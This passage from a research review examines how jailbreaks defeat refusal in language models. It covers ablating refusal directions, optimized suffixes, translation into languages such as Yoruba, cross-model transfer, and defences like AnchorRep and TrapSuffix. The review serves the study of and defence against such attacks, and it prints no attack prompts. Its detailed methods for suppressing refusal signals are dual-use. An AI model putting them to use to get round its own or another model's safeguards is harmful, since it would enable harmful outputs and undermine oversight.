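Any combination of the vectors with non-negative weights is also a refusal direction, so the vectors define a cone. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

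The directions in a cone could still belong to a single mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers can mix them. In one test, ablating one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

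Several directions nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal, although each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, the jailbreak success rate rose with each direction added to the set being ablated, and ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the usual refusal direction. Ablating several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce this improvement, which is good evidence that the new directions aren't just copies of the usual one.

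A hypothetical model refuses when the sum of two independent signals exceeds 6. A plain harmful request produces signals of 5 and 4, so the model refuses. Ablating either signal stops the refusal, because the other is below 6 on its own. One jailbreak could work by lowering the first signal and another by lowering the second. A researcher who measured only the first signal would conclude that the second jailbreak hadn't affected the refusal mechanism.

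Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can affect one of the independent directions by optimizing suffixes with an extra term that rewarded reducing activity along it. The suffixes greatly reduced this activity and got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. A jailbreak can therefore work by reducing activity along this direction, but the researchers didn't test whether ordinary suffixes or role-plays do so.

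The directions may also be less distinct than they seem. The researchers trained every direction on the same example answers and refusals, which they had generated with the usual refusal direction, and they acknowledge that sharing these targets may limit how different the mechanisms can be. Still, several refusal directions could help explain why Llama 2 models with their default system message kept refusing after Arditi and colleagues removed one.

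### Requests in other languages

Translation is the clearest example of how a prompt could avoid refusal without suppressing any safety mechanism. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

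One might expect such a model to have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, with a poor one for Yoruba. The researchers instead found that the refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Ablating the English direction made models comply much more in all the languages. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. (The 2026 study of languages with few resources found more variation between languages.)

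In Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%. So when Gemma refuses in Yoruba, it mostly relies on the same signal as in English. Harmful requests in Yoruba often seem to produce too little of that signal to trigger a refusal.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in many languages. They measured separation with the silhouette score. If *a* is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group, the score is

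$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over all the prompts. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The table compares it with the share of harmful requests that two of the models answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, answered | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, answered | Gemma 2 9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
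| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the best separation in both models, and in Gemma the language with the worst separation has by far the highest compliance. But the explanation doesn't work for Llama, where Yoruba has better separation than German and more than twenty times the compliance. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. One possible reason is that the researchers removed harmful requests with low refusal scores when they prepared the data for finding each language's direction. If they also did so before measuring separation, the Yoruba sample would have contained mainly requests that Llama recognized as harmful.

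The positions of individual prompts support the explanation better. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between those they refused and the harmless ones, as if the models had only partly detected the harm.

If this is right, translation and gibberish suffixes both result in a weak refusal signal, but for different reasons. A suffix interferes with a signal that the request would otherwise produce, while a translated request produces a weak signal because the model never responded strongly to the harm. Two models could both be vulnerable to requests in Yoruba because neither had much safety training in it. This explanation, based on gaps in training, doesn't require the models to share a weakness in how they refuse.

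### Restoring the refusal signal

All of these studies leave open how much of each jailbreak's success depends on the weak signal. To find out, researchers could restore the signal while leaving the jailbreak in place. If **a** is the activation on the plain request, **a**′ the activation with the jailbreak, and **r̂** the refusal direction scaled to length one, the restored activation is

$$\mathbf{a}'' = \mathbf{a}' + \big(\langle \mathbf{a}, \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

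This returns the refusal component to its value on the plain request and keeps every other change the jailbreak made. The addition should be no larger than this, because a large enough push makes the model refuse any request. The chat-template tokens would be a natural place for the addition, since they follow the request in both prompts.

The result for each kind of jailbreak could then be the fraction of lost refusals that come back:

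$$F = \frac{\text{refusal rate after restoring} - \text{refusal rate with jailbreak}}{\text{refusal rate on plain requests} - \text{refusal rate with jailbreak}}.$$

For example, a model might refuse 95% of plain requests, 15% of those with a jailbreak, and 75% of the jailbroken requests once the signal is restored to normal. Restoring the signal would recover 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, so *F* would be 75%, and about a quarter of the jailbreak's effect would have to come from something else. If *F* were close to 1 for suffixes, role-plays and persuasive rewordings, they would all depend on the same last step.

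That alone wouldn't show whether they weaken the signal in the same way. Restoring the harmfulness component at the end of the request, and letting the model compute its own refusal signal from there, would help to separate the possibilities:

| What the jailbreak does | Restoring harmfulness | Restoring refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the request look harmless | Refusals return | Refusals return |
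| Stops harmfulness from triggering refusal | Little change | Refusals return |
| Gets an answer despite the refusal signal | Little change | Little change |

On the evidence above, persuasive rewordings and translations should often fit the first row, and optimized suffixes the second. The harmfulness test needs a model in which adding the harmfulness direction has a strong effect. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 8B refuse up to 94% of harmless requests this way, but the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2. We could therefore conclude little from a failure to restore refusals in those two models.

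Wang and colleagues ran a related test on translated requests. They computed a jailbreak vector for translation by subtracting the model's average activation on refused harmful requests from its average on answered ones. Subtracting this vector from the activations of answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them, and adding it to those of refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them. The vector probably contains much of the refusal direction, but it also contains anything else that distinguishes the two groups, so the test doesn't isolate the refusal signal.

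Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery came closer to isolating it by removing the harmfulness component from their jailbreak vectors. But they pushed every prompt by a fixed amount instead of restoring its original signal, so their results can't give *F* for each kind of jailbreak. MPT 7B would be a good model to start with because its jailbreak vectors worked almost as well without the harmfulness component. If any of these models has a route to compliance that bypasses the usual signal, it is probably MPT 7B.

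## Do models share a mechanism, or only the behaviour it produces?

Two models that fall for the same jailbreak may share a refusal mechanism or may only behave alike. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because models that behave alike also tend to have similar representations and overlapping training data, and often come from the same developer. Researchers can learn more by changing one model and seeing whether jailbreaks transfer better or worse, or by carrying part of one model into another and seeing whether it still works. The experiments so far give good evidence that models share behaviour and that their refusal directions play the same role. The evidence for shared geometry is much weaker, mainly because the most direct test fitted its mapping between models on harmful and harmless requests instead of unrelated text.

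### Making two models more alike

After finding a correlation between model similarity and jailbreak transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make pairs of models more similar. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the replies of another (the teacher). They then tested jailbreaks developed on the student against the teacher. The models in each of the three pairs came from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B.

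The researchers fine-tuned each student on its teacher's replies to the 52,000 everyday instructions in Alpaca. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals generated by the student itself. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. For Gemma and the larger Qwen, the neighbour score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that their lists of 100 nearest neighbours shared about 59 prompts, up from about 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer also rose in all three pairs, for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for suffixes that the researchers optimized on the students before and after distillation.

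The 2025 version of the paper says that the induced similarity "causally improves the transferability of jailbreaks". The experiment goes beyond correlation because the researchers changed the student and observed the result, but they changed its behaviour along with its representations. A student that learns to give the teacher's replies will behave more like the teacher, and in Gupta and colleagues' theorem identical behaviour is enough for transfer, whatever the representations look like.

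The similarity score may partly reflect this change in behaviour. The 10,000 prompts in the original similarity test also came from Alpaca. If the researchers kept that test, they measured each student on prompts it had just learned to answer like its teacher.

The timing doesn't fit the similarity explanation very well either. Similarity jumped early and then levelled off. If it drove transfer, transfer should have done the same, but the two curves don't match. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

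Distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity. The paper doesn't report whether jailbreaks transferred more between the two models afterwards. That result could have helped to distinguish the explanations, because an increase in transfer would have come from something other than similarity.

### Why the transfer score can rise

The way Angell and colleagues measured transfer in this experiment also leaves room for another explanation. They took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged how successful these were on the teacher:

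$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{|S_\tau|}\sum_{p \in S_\tau} \delta_{\text{teacher}}(p), \qquad S_\tau = \{\,p : \mu_{\text{student}}(p) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

Here μ and δ are a prompt's strength and success, as before, and τ is a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. Distillation doesn't change the teacher, so each existing jailbreak's δ stays the same apart from sampling noise. The average can rise only because a different set of prompts is now strong on the student.

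Jailbreaks could transfer from student to teacher at a higher rate after distillation because the student has come to share the teacher's weaknesses, or because it has become harder to jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on the student before distillation and 300 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. After training on the added refusals, the student resists 500 of these prompts, nearly all of which never worked on the teacher. If 280 of the remaining 500 work on the teacher, the rate rises to 56%, even though the student shares no new weaknesses with the teacher. Comparing the number of prompts that are strong on the student before and after distillation would show how much this matters.

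The optimized suffixes are better evidence because they are new prompts. Suffixes optimized on the distilled students worked better on the teachers at every threshold. But the search may have found stronger suffixes because the students were more resistant, as with the imitations of Claude, so these results also need a control. One control would be to fine-tune each student on its own harmless replies, with the same added refusals.

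The experiment is therefore evidence that shared behaviour is a cause of transfer. Shared representations may also contribute, but the experiment doesn't test whether the student's refusal direction came to resemble the teacher's.

### Attacks that copy vectors instead of text

Gupta and colleagues tested attacks that should transfer between two models only if the models use the same internal coordinates. They first trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed. Pixel changes that fooled one classifier usually worked about as well on the others, but changes made directly to one classifier's activations rarely worked on another, except occasionally at the first layer. The networks shared data, design and accuracy, but this wasn't enough to give them the same coordinates.

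For language models, the researchers optimized a set of vectors to insert before the vectors that represent a request's tokens. Unlike a suffix, the inserted vectors don't correspond to any text. The researchers attacked eight models, five times each, and tested the resulting attacks on other models whose token vectors have the same length. Success on the original model varied a lot between runs, but even the effective attacks almost never increased harmful output on another model.

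As in Gupta and colleagues' mathematical model, failures of this kind are only weak evidence that the models have different geometry. Average cosines between the activations of independent models were below 0.05, yet some of these pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another and ignores rotation. These pairs might have nearly the same arrangement in different coordinates, or they might score highly by chance, since the researchers used only 100 prompts and very long vectors.

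The vectors did transfer when the models had closely matching coordinates. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, for a total of 13 models. Average cosines between these versions were above 0.9, and many attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were made on. This is a stronger kind of sharing than shared geometry, because the attacks transferred without a fitted mapping. But the versions inherited their coordinates from the same parent model, so we can infer little from this about models from different developers.

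Gupta and colleagues studied how optimized text suffixes transfer among 16 vision-language models, which are language models with an added component for reading images. Using no images, they optimized each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target model. They found some evidence that suffixes transfer better between models built on the same language model, and little evidence that the image component mattered.

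These results fit the idea that text attacks depend on shared behaviour while vector attacks depend on shared coordinates. But the range from 0% to 100% shows that text attacks don't always transfer. Attacks transfer better between models built on the same language model, but those models share their pretraining and most of their representations as well as their behaviour, so this doesn't favour any one explanation.

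### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

Image jailbreaks challenge the idea that similar behaviour is enough for a jailbreak to transfer between models. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues had little success finding images that transferred between vision-language models, even when they optimized the images on eight models at once. Rando and colleagues independently reported the same problem that year.

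Gupta and colleagues explain this by the way many such models process images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projector converts these into vectors that the language model can read alongside text. An image therefore acts like a change to the language model's representations. The researchers found no pair of models whose representations of images were similar just after the projector.

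They then bypassed the projector by optimizing its output vectors directly, using only the language model that follows. These attacks did transfer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the projectors make image attacks specific to one model, while the language models are similar enough for attacks on them to transfer.

This explains where the models differ, but an image is still an input to the whole model. If two vision-language models computed nearly the same function of images and text, an image that jailbroke one should usually jailbreak the other, even with very different projectors. The failures to transfer imply that the models respond differently to these images, even though they may describe ordinary photographs in much the same way. Similar behaviour on ordinary inputs is therefore not always enough for jailbreaks to transfer. Text jailbreaks might transfer more easily because language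 models learn to handle text in more similar ways than projectors learn to handle images.

### Carrying a refusal direction into another architecture

A more direct test of shared geometry is to transfer a refusal direction from one model to another and remove it there. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this between models that process text in very different ways. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are transformers, which use attention. Falcon-Mamba 7B and the newer Falcon3-Mamba 7B are state-space models, which update a running summary of the text as they process it instead of using attention.

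The researchers ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate the first model's refusal direction, then removed the translated direction from the second model's activations while it processed harmful requests. They compared this with removing the second model's own refusal direction. As a control, they removed a random direction that had gone through the same map and had no component along the second model's refusal direction.

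The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, as judged by a safety classifier. The study used 200 requests per condition.

| Direction carried from → to | Nothing removed | Own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
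| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The second column of percentages is good evidence that refusal directions play the same role in different models. Removing a model's own refusal direction made it answer many more harmful requests, whether or not the model used attention, so this role isn't specific to transformers. The direction doesn't account for all of the safety behaviour, since without it the state-space models still gave no unsafe reply to more than half of the requests.

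The mapped directions were about as effective as the models' own, and in Llama, the one mapped from Falcon-Mamba worked better than Llama's own. Most of the extra replies were coherent, so the higher rate isn't just a result of the judge misclassifying a broken model's output.

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the test with a map that could only rotate the activations, after putting each dimension on a common scale. Removing Llama's mapped direction from Falcon-Mamba led to 44.0% unsafe replies, compared with 9.0% for a random direction. Results on other designs were mixed. In RWKV-6, a different kind of model without attention, removing the mapped direction led to 54.7% unsafe replies, but removing a random one led to 32.3%. In Zamba2, which combines attention with Mamba layers, 8.9% of replies were unsafe before any removal. This rose to 93.3% when the researchers removed the mapped direction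 from the output of the Mamba layers, but only to 16.7% when they removed it from the attention output.

In the same study, a jailbreak prompt that demands a particular opening to the reply succeeded on 98% of requests in both Mistral and Falcon-Mamba, but on only 25% in Llama. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model without attention, so a weakness specific to attention can't explain the jailbreak's success there. The rates also don't follow architecture, because Mistral and Llama are both transformers, yet Mistral's rate is far closer to Falcon-Mamba's than to Llama's.

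### The data used to fit the map

The test does not establish shared geometry as defined earlier, because Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts. A map fitted on those prompts can line up two refusal directions even if the models have nothing else in common.

Suppose model A's activations are around **a** for harmful prompts and −**a** for harmless ones, model B's are around **b** and −**b**, and all other variation in the two models is unrelated. If the columns of *X*_A and *X*_B hold the activations for the same *N* prompts, the best rotation is

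$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_A - X_B \rVert_F.$$

It depends on the product

$$X_B X_A^\top \approx N\,\mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{a}^\top,$$

and the solution turns **a** to point along **b**. A's refusal direction therefore arrives on top of B's, and removing it works just as well as removing B's own. The models in this example share only the fact that each separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

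A rotation can turn any single direction onto any other. This contradicts Bosco and Srinivasan's argument that a rotation can't create a match in this way because it has no freedom to build a new direction. A rotation can match many directions at once only if the angles between them are the same in both models, and testing one refusal direction doesn't check that.

Even random directions passed through the more flexible map could end up with a cosine of 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction, when chance would give about 0.01. The researchers therefore had to remove the refusal component from their random control. That control shows that removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause unsafe replies, but it doesn't establish that the map would have found the refusal direction if it had been fitted without harmful prompts.

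In one of two further checks, they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, and a harm detector transferred from one model to the other then did no better than chance. But the mismatching may have paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would also have stopped each group from lining up with the same group in the other model. Shuffling prompts only within each group would show whether the rotation needs more than that group-level match.

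In the other check, the researchers left out one of eight categories of harmful prompt at a time. The carried detector did well and badly on the same categories as the target model's own detector, with a correlation of 0.99. The same pattern would appear if the map had merely found the target's own direction, although the researchers take the result to rule that out.

The best evidence of a deeper match comes from a test with very few labels. The researchers used 4 to 64 labelled prompts from the target model either to fit the map or to find a refusal direction from scratch, then tested both directions on an unfamiliar category of harm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the direction found from scratch caught 62.8%. The source model's direction was based on many more labels, and it seems to have carried over some information about kinds of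 harm that the target's few labels didn't cover.

The missing test is to fit the map on unrelated text. If the mapped direction still controlled refusal, refusal would have to occupy a similar position in both models relative to everything else they represent.

### Pushing models' representations apart

If similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer between models, making the representations less similar should reduce transfer. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea by training a small add-on to a model. The add-on made the model's representations of 30 harmful prompts less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of another, unchanged model. Other parts of the training pushed harmful prompts towards refusal and kept ordinary replies the same.

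In a test of five defended models on 2,000 suffix attacks from 20 source models, at most 1.1% of the attacks worked on any defended model after manual checks. The only large drop was on Mistral, from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models started at only about 1% to 6%, so there was little transfer for the defences to remove.

The defence works, but probably not because the representations are less similar. Wertheizer and colleagues trained versions of Mistral with different amounts of repulsion:

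| | No repulsion | Chosen amount | Strong repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other model on harmful prompts | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Rise in refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, in percentage points | 32.4 | 4.1 | 49.0 |

The rest of the training eliminated transfer without the repulsion term, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The repulsion term therefore seems to have helped keep the defence usable.

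The defended models also became more resistant to attacks made directly on them. Across five attack methods and five models, attacks succeeded less often in 21 of 25 cases and more often in none. If the defence had only removed a similarity to other models, these direct attacks should have worked about as well as before.

Some attacks that count as failures still got past refusal. The defended models often gave fluent replies with no usable content, such as instructions for a made-up device. Manual checks rightly scored these replies as harmless, but the models hadn't refused, so a transferred suffix might still be suppressing their refusal signal.

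Wertheizer and colleagues also compared similarity and suffix transfer in 13 undefended models. Within model families, the rank correlation between CKA similarity and transfer was 0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share fewer suffix jailbreaks. Three other similarity measures also gave negative correlations across families, down to −0.69. These results bear on the main doubt about Angell and colleagues' correlation, that it might be due to model families.

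The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity on harmful prompts and used only suffixes, while Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts and many kinds of jailbreak. A few easily jailbroken models could also distort the correlations, because suffixes from nearly any source would work on them. Even so, the negative correlations make it harder to argue that general similarity is enough for jailbreaks to transfer.

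### Copies that resist the original's jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can also fail to transfer between a model and a slightly altered copy of it. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B to resist suffix searches, changing the models only through a small add-on. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 2 points for Qwen and Llama and by about 4 for Vicuna.

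One attack method designed for transfer succeeded on 89% of requests in the original Qwen model, 38% in the original Llama and 81% in the original Vicuna. When the researchers tried the same suffixes on the corresponding copies, the success rate was zero. The copies probably still represent ordinary text much as the originals do, since so little else changed. If so, general similarity isn't enough for jailbreaks to transfer. Angell and colleagues' 20 models didn't allow a comparison like this one, which is close to comparing two models that differ only in how they respond to attacks.

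Du and colleagues describe transfer as near zero in both directions, but the result from the copies to the originals is harder to interpret. They found that suffixes made on the copies failed on the copies themselves, so failures on the originals are weak evidence about transfer. In some cases these suffixes still had limited success on the originals.

The researchers' counting rule may also hide successful attacks on the copies. The defence steers attackers towards suffixes that contain certain rare tokens, so that a filter can recognize them. If a suffix contains one of these tokens, the researchers don't count the attack as successful, even when the model gives a harmful answer. In the main test of the defence, the method designed for transfer got harmful answers to 91 of 300 requests across the three copies, but the reported success rate was 0% because all 91 suffixes contained one of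 the tokens.

The rule is reasonable for judging the defence, but not for determining whether two models share a weakness. If the copies' own suffixes jailbreak them nearly a third of the time and the original models' suffixes never do, the case against general similarity is even stronger. The original models' suffixes had no particular reason to contain the markers, so their zero success rate on the copies is probably real.

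Suffixes made on the copies still worked on some other companies' models. On Yi-1.5 9B, suffixes made on the Qwen copy succeeded on 51% of requests, up from 25% for those made on the original Qwen. With Llama, the success rate fell from 47% for the original's suffixes to 11% for the copy's. Changing how a source model responds to suffixes can therefore increase or reduce transfer to an unrelated model. These results don't show whether the copies kept the originals' refusal direction. Finding the direction in each original and removing that same direction from its copy would show whether the defence changed the refusal mechanism or only how suffixes affect it.

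### Varying training data and similarity separately

None of these experiments changed representations while keeping behaviour fixed, or the reverse. Distillation could do so if researchers trained four versions of the same student instead of one:

| | Similarity to the teacher held at its starting level | Similarity to the teacher raised |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns from its own harmless replies | Neither changes | Only representations become more alike |
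| Student learns from the teacher's harmless replies | Only behaviour becomes more alike | Both become more alike |

An extra term in the training objective could reward or penalize similarity to the teacher, much as Wertheizer and colleagues' repulsion term does. The researchers would need to measure similarity on new prompts and in the middle layers, because activations near the output have to change when the replies do. They would also need to check that each version's replies had moved towards the teacher's or stayed the same, as planned.

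If the transfer rates were 20% and 25% in the top row and 45% and 50% in the bottom row, learning from the teacher's replies would add 25 percentage points and raising similarity would add 5, so behaviour would matter much more than representations. If the rates were instead 20% and 45% in the top row and 25% and 50% in the bottom row, representations would matter more. It may be impossible to teach a student the teacher's replies without also raising similarity. The two explanations would then be less distinct in real language models than in Gupta and colleagues' mathematical model.

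The experiment should test every student on the same pool of jailbreaks and compare them using the symmetric ratio described earlier instead of the raw transfer rate. With the raw rate, a student that has only become harder to jailbreak could look more like its teacher. The experiment would also need several students of each kind, trained with different random seeds, because testing a single student, even on thousands of prompts, can't show whether a difference came from chance in its training.

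A second version could vary the refusals instead of the harmless replies, training some students on the teacher's refusals and others on their own. For each student, researchers could use unrelated text to fit a map from the teacher's representations to the student's, use it to translate the teacher's refusal direction, and measure how much refusal falls when they remove that direction from the student. They could then compare students that resemble the teacher equally in behaviour and general representations. If jailbreaks transferred to the teacher best from the students whose refusals fell most, that would be evidence that transfer depends on a shared refusal mechanism.
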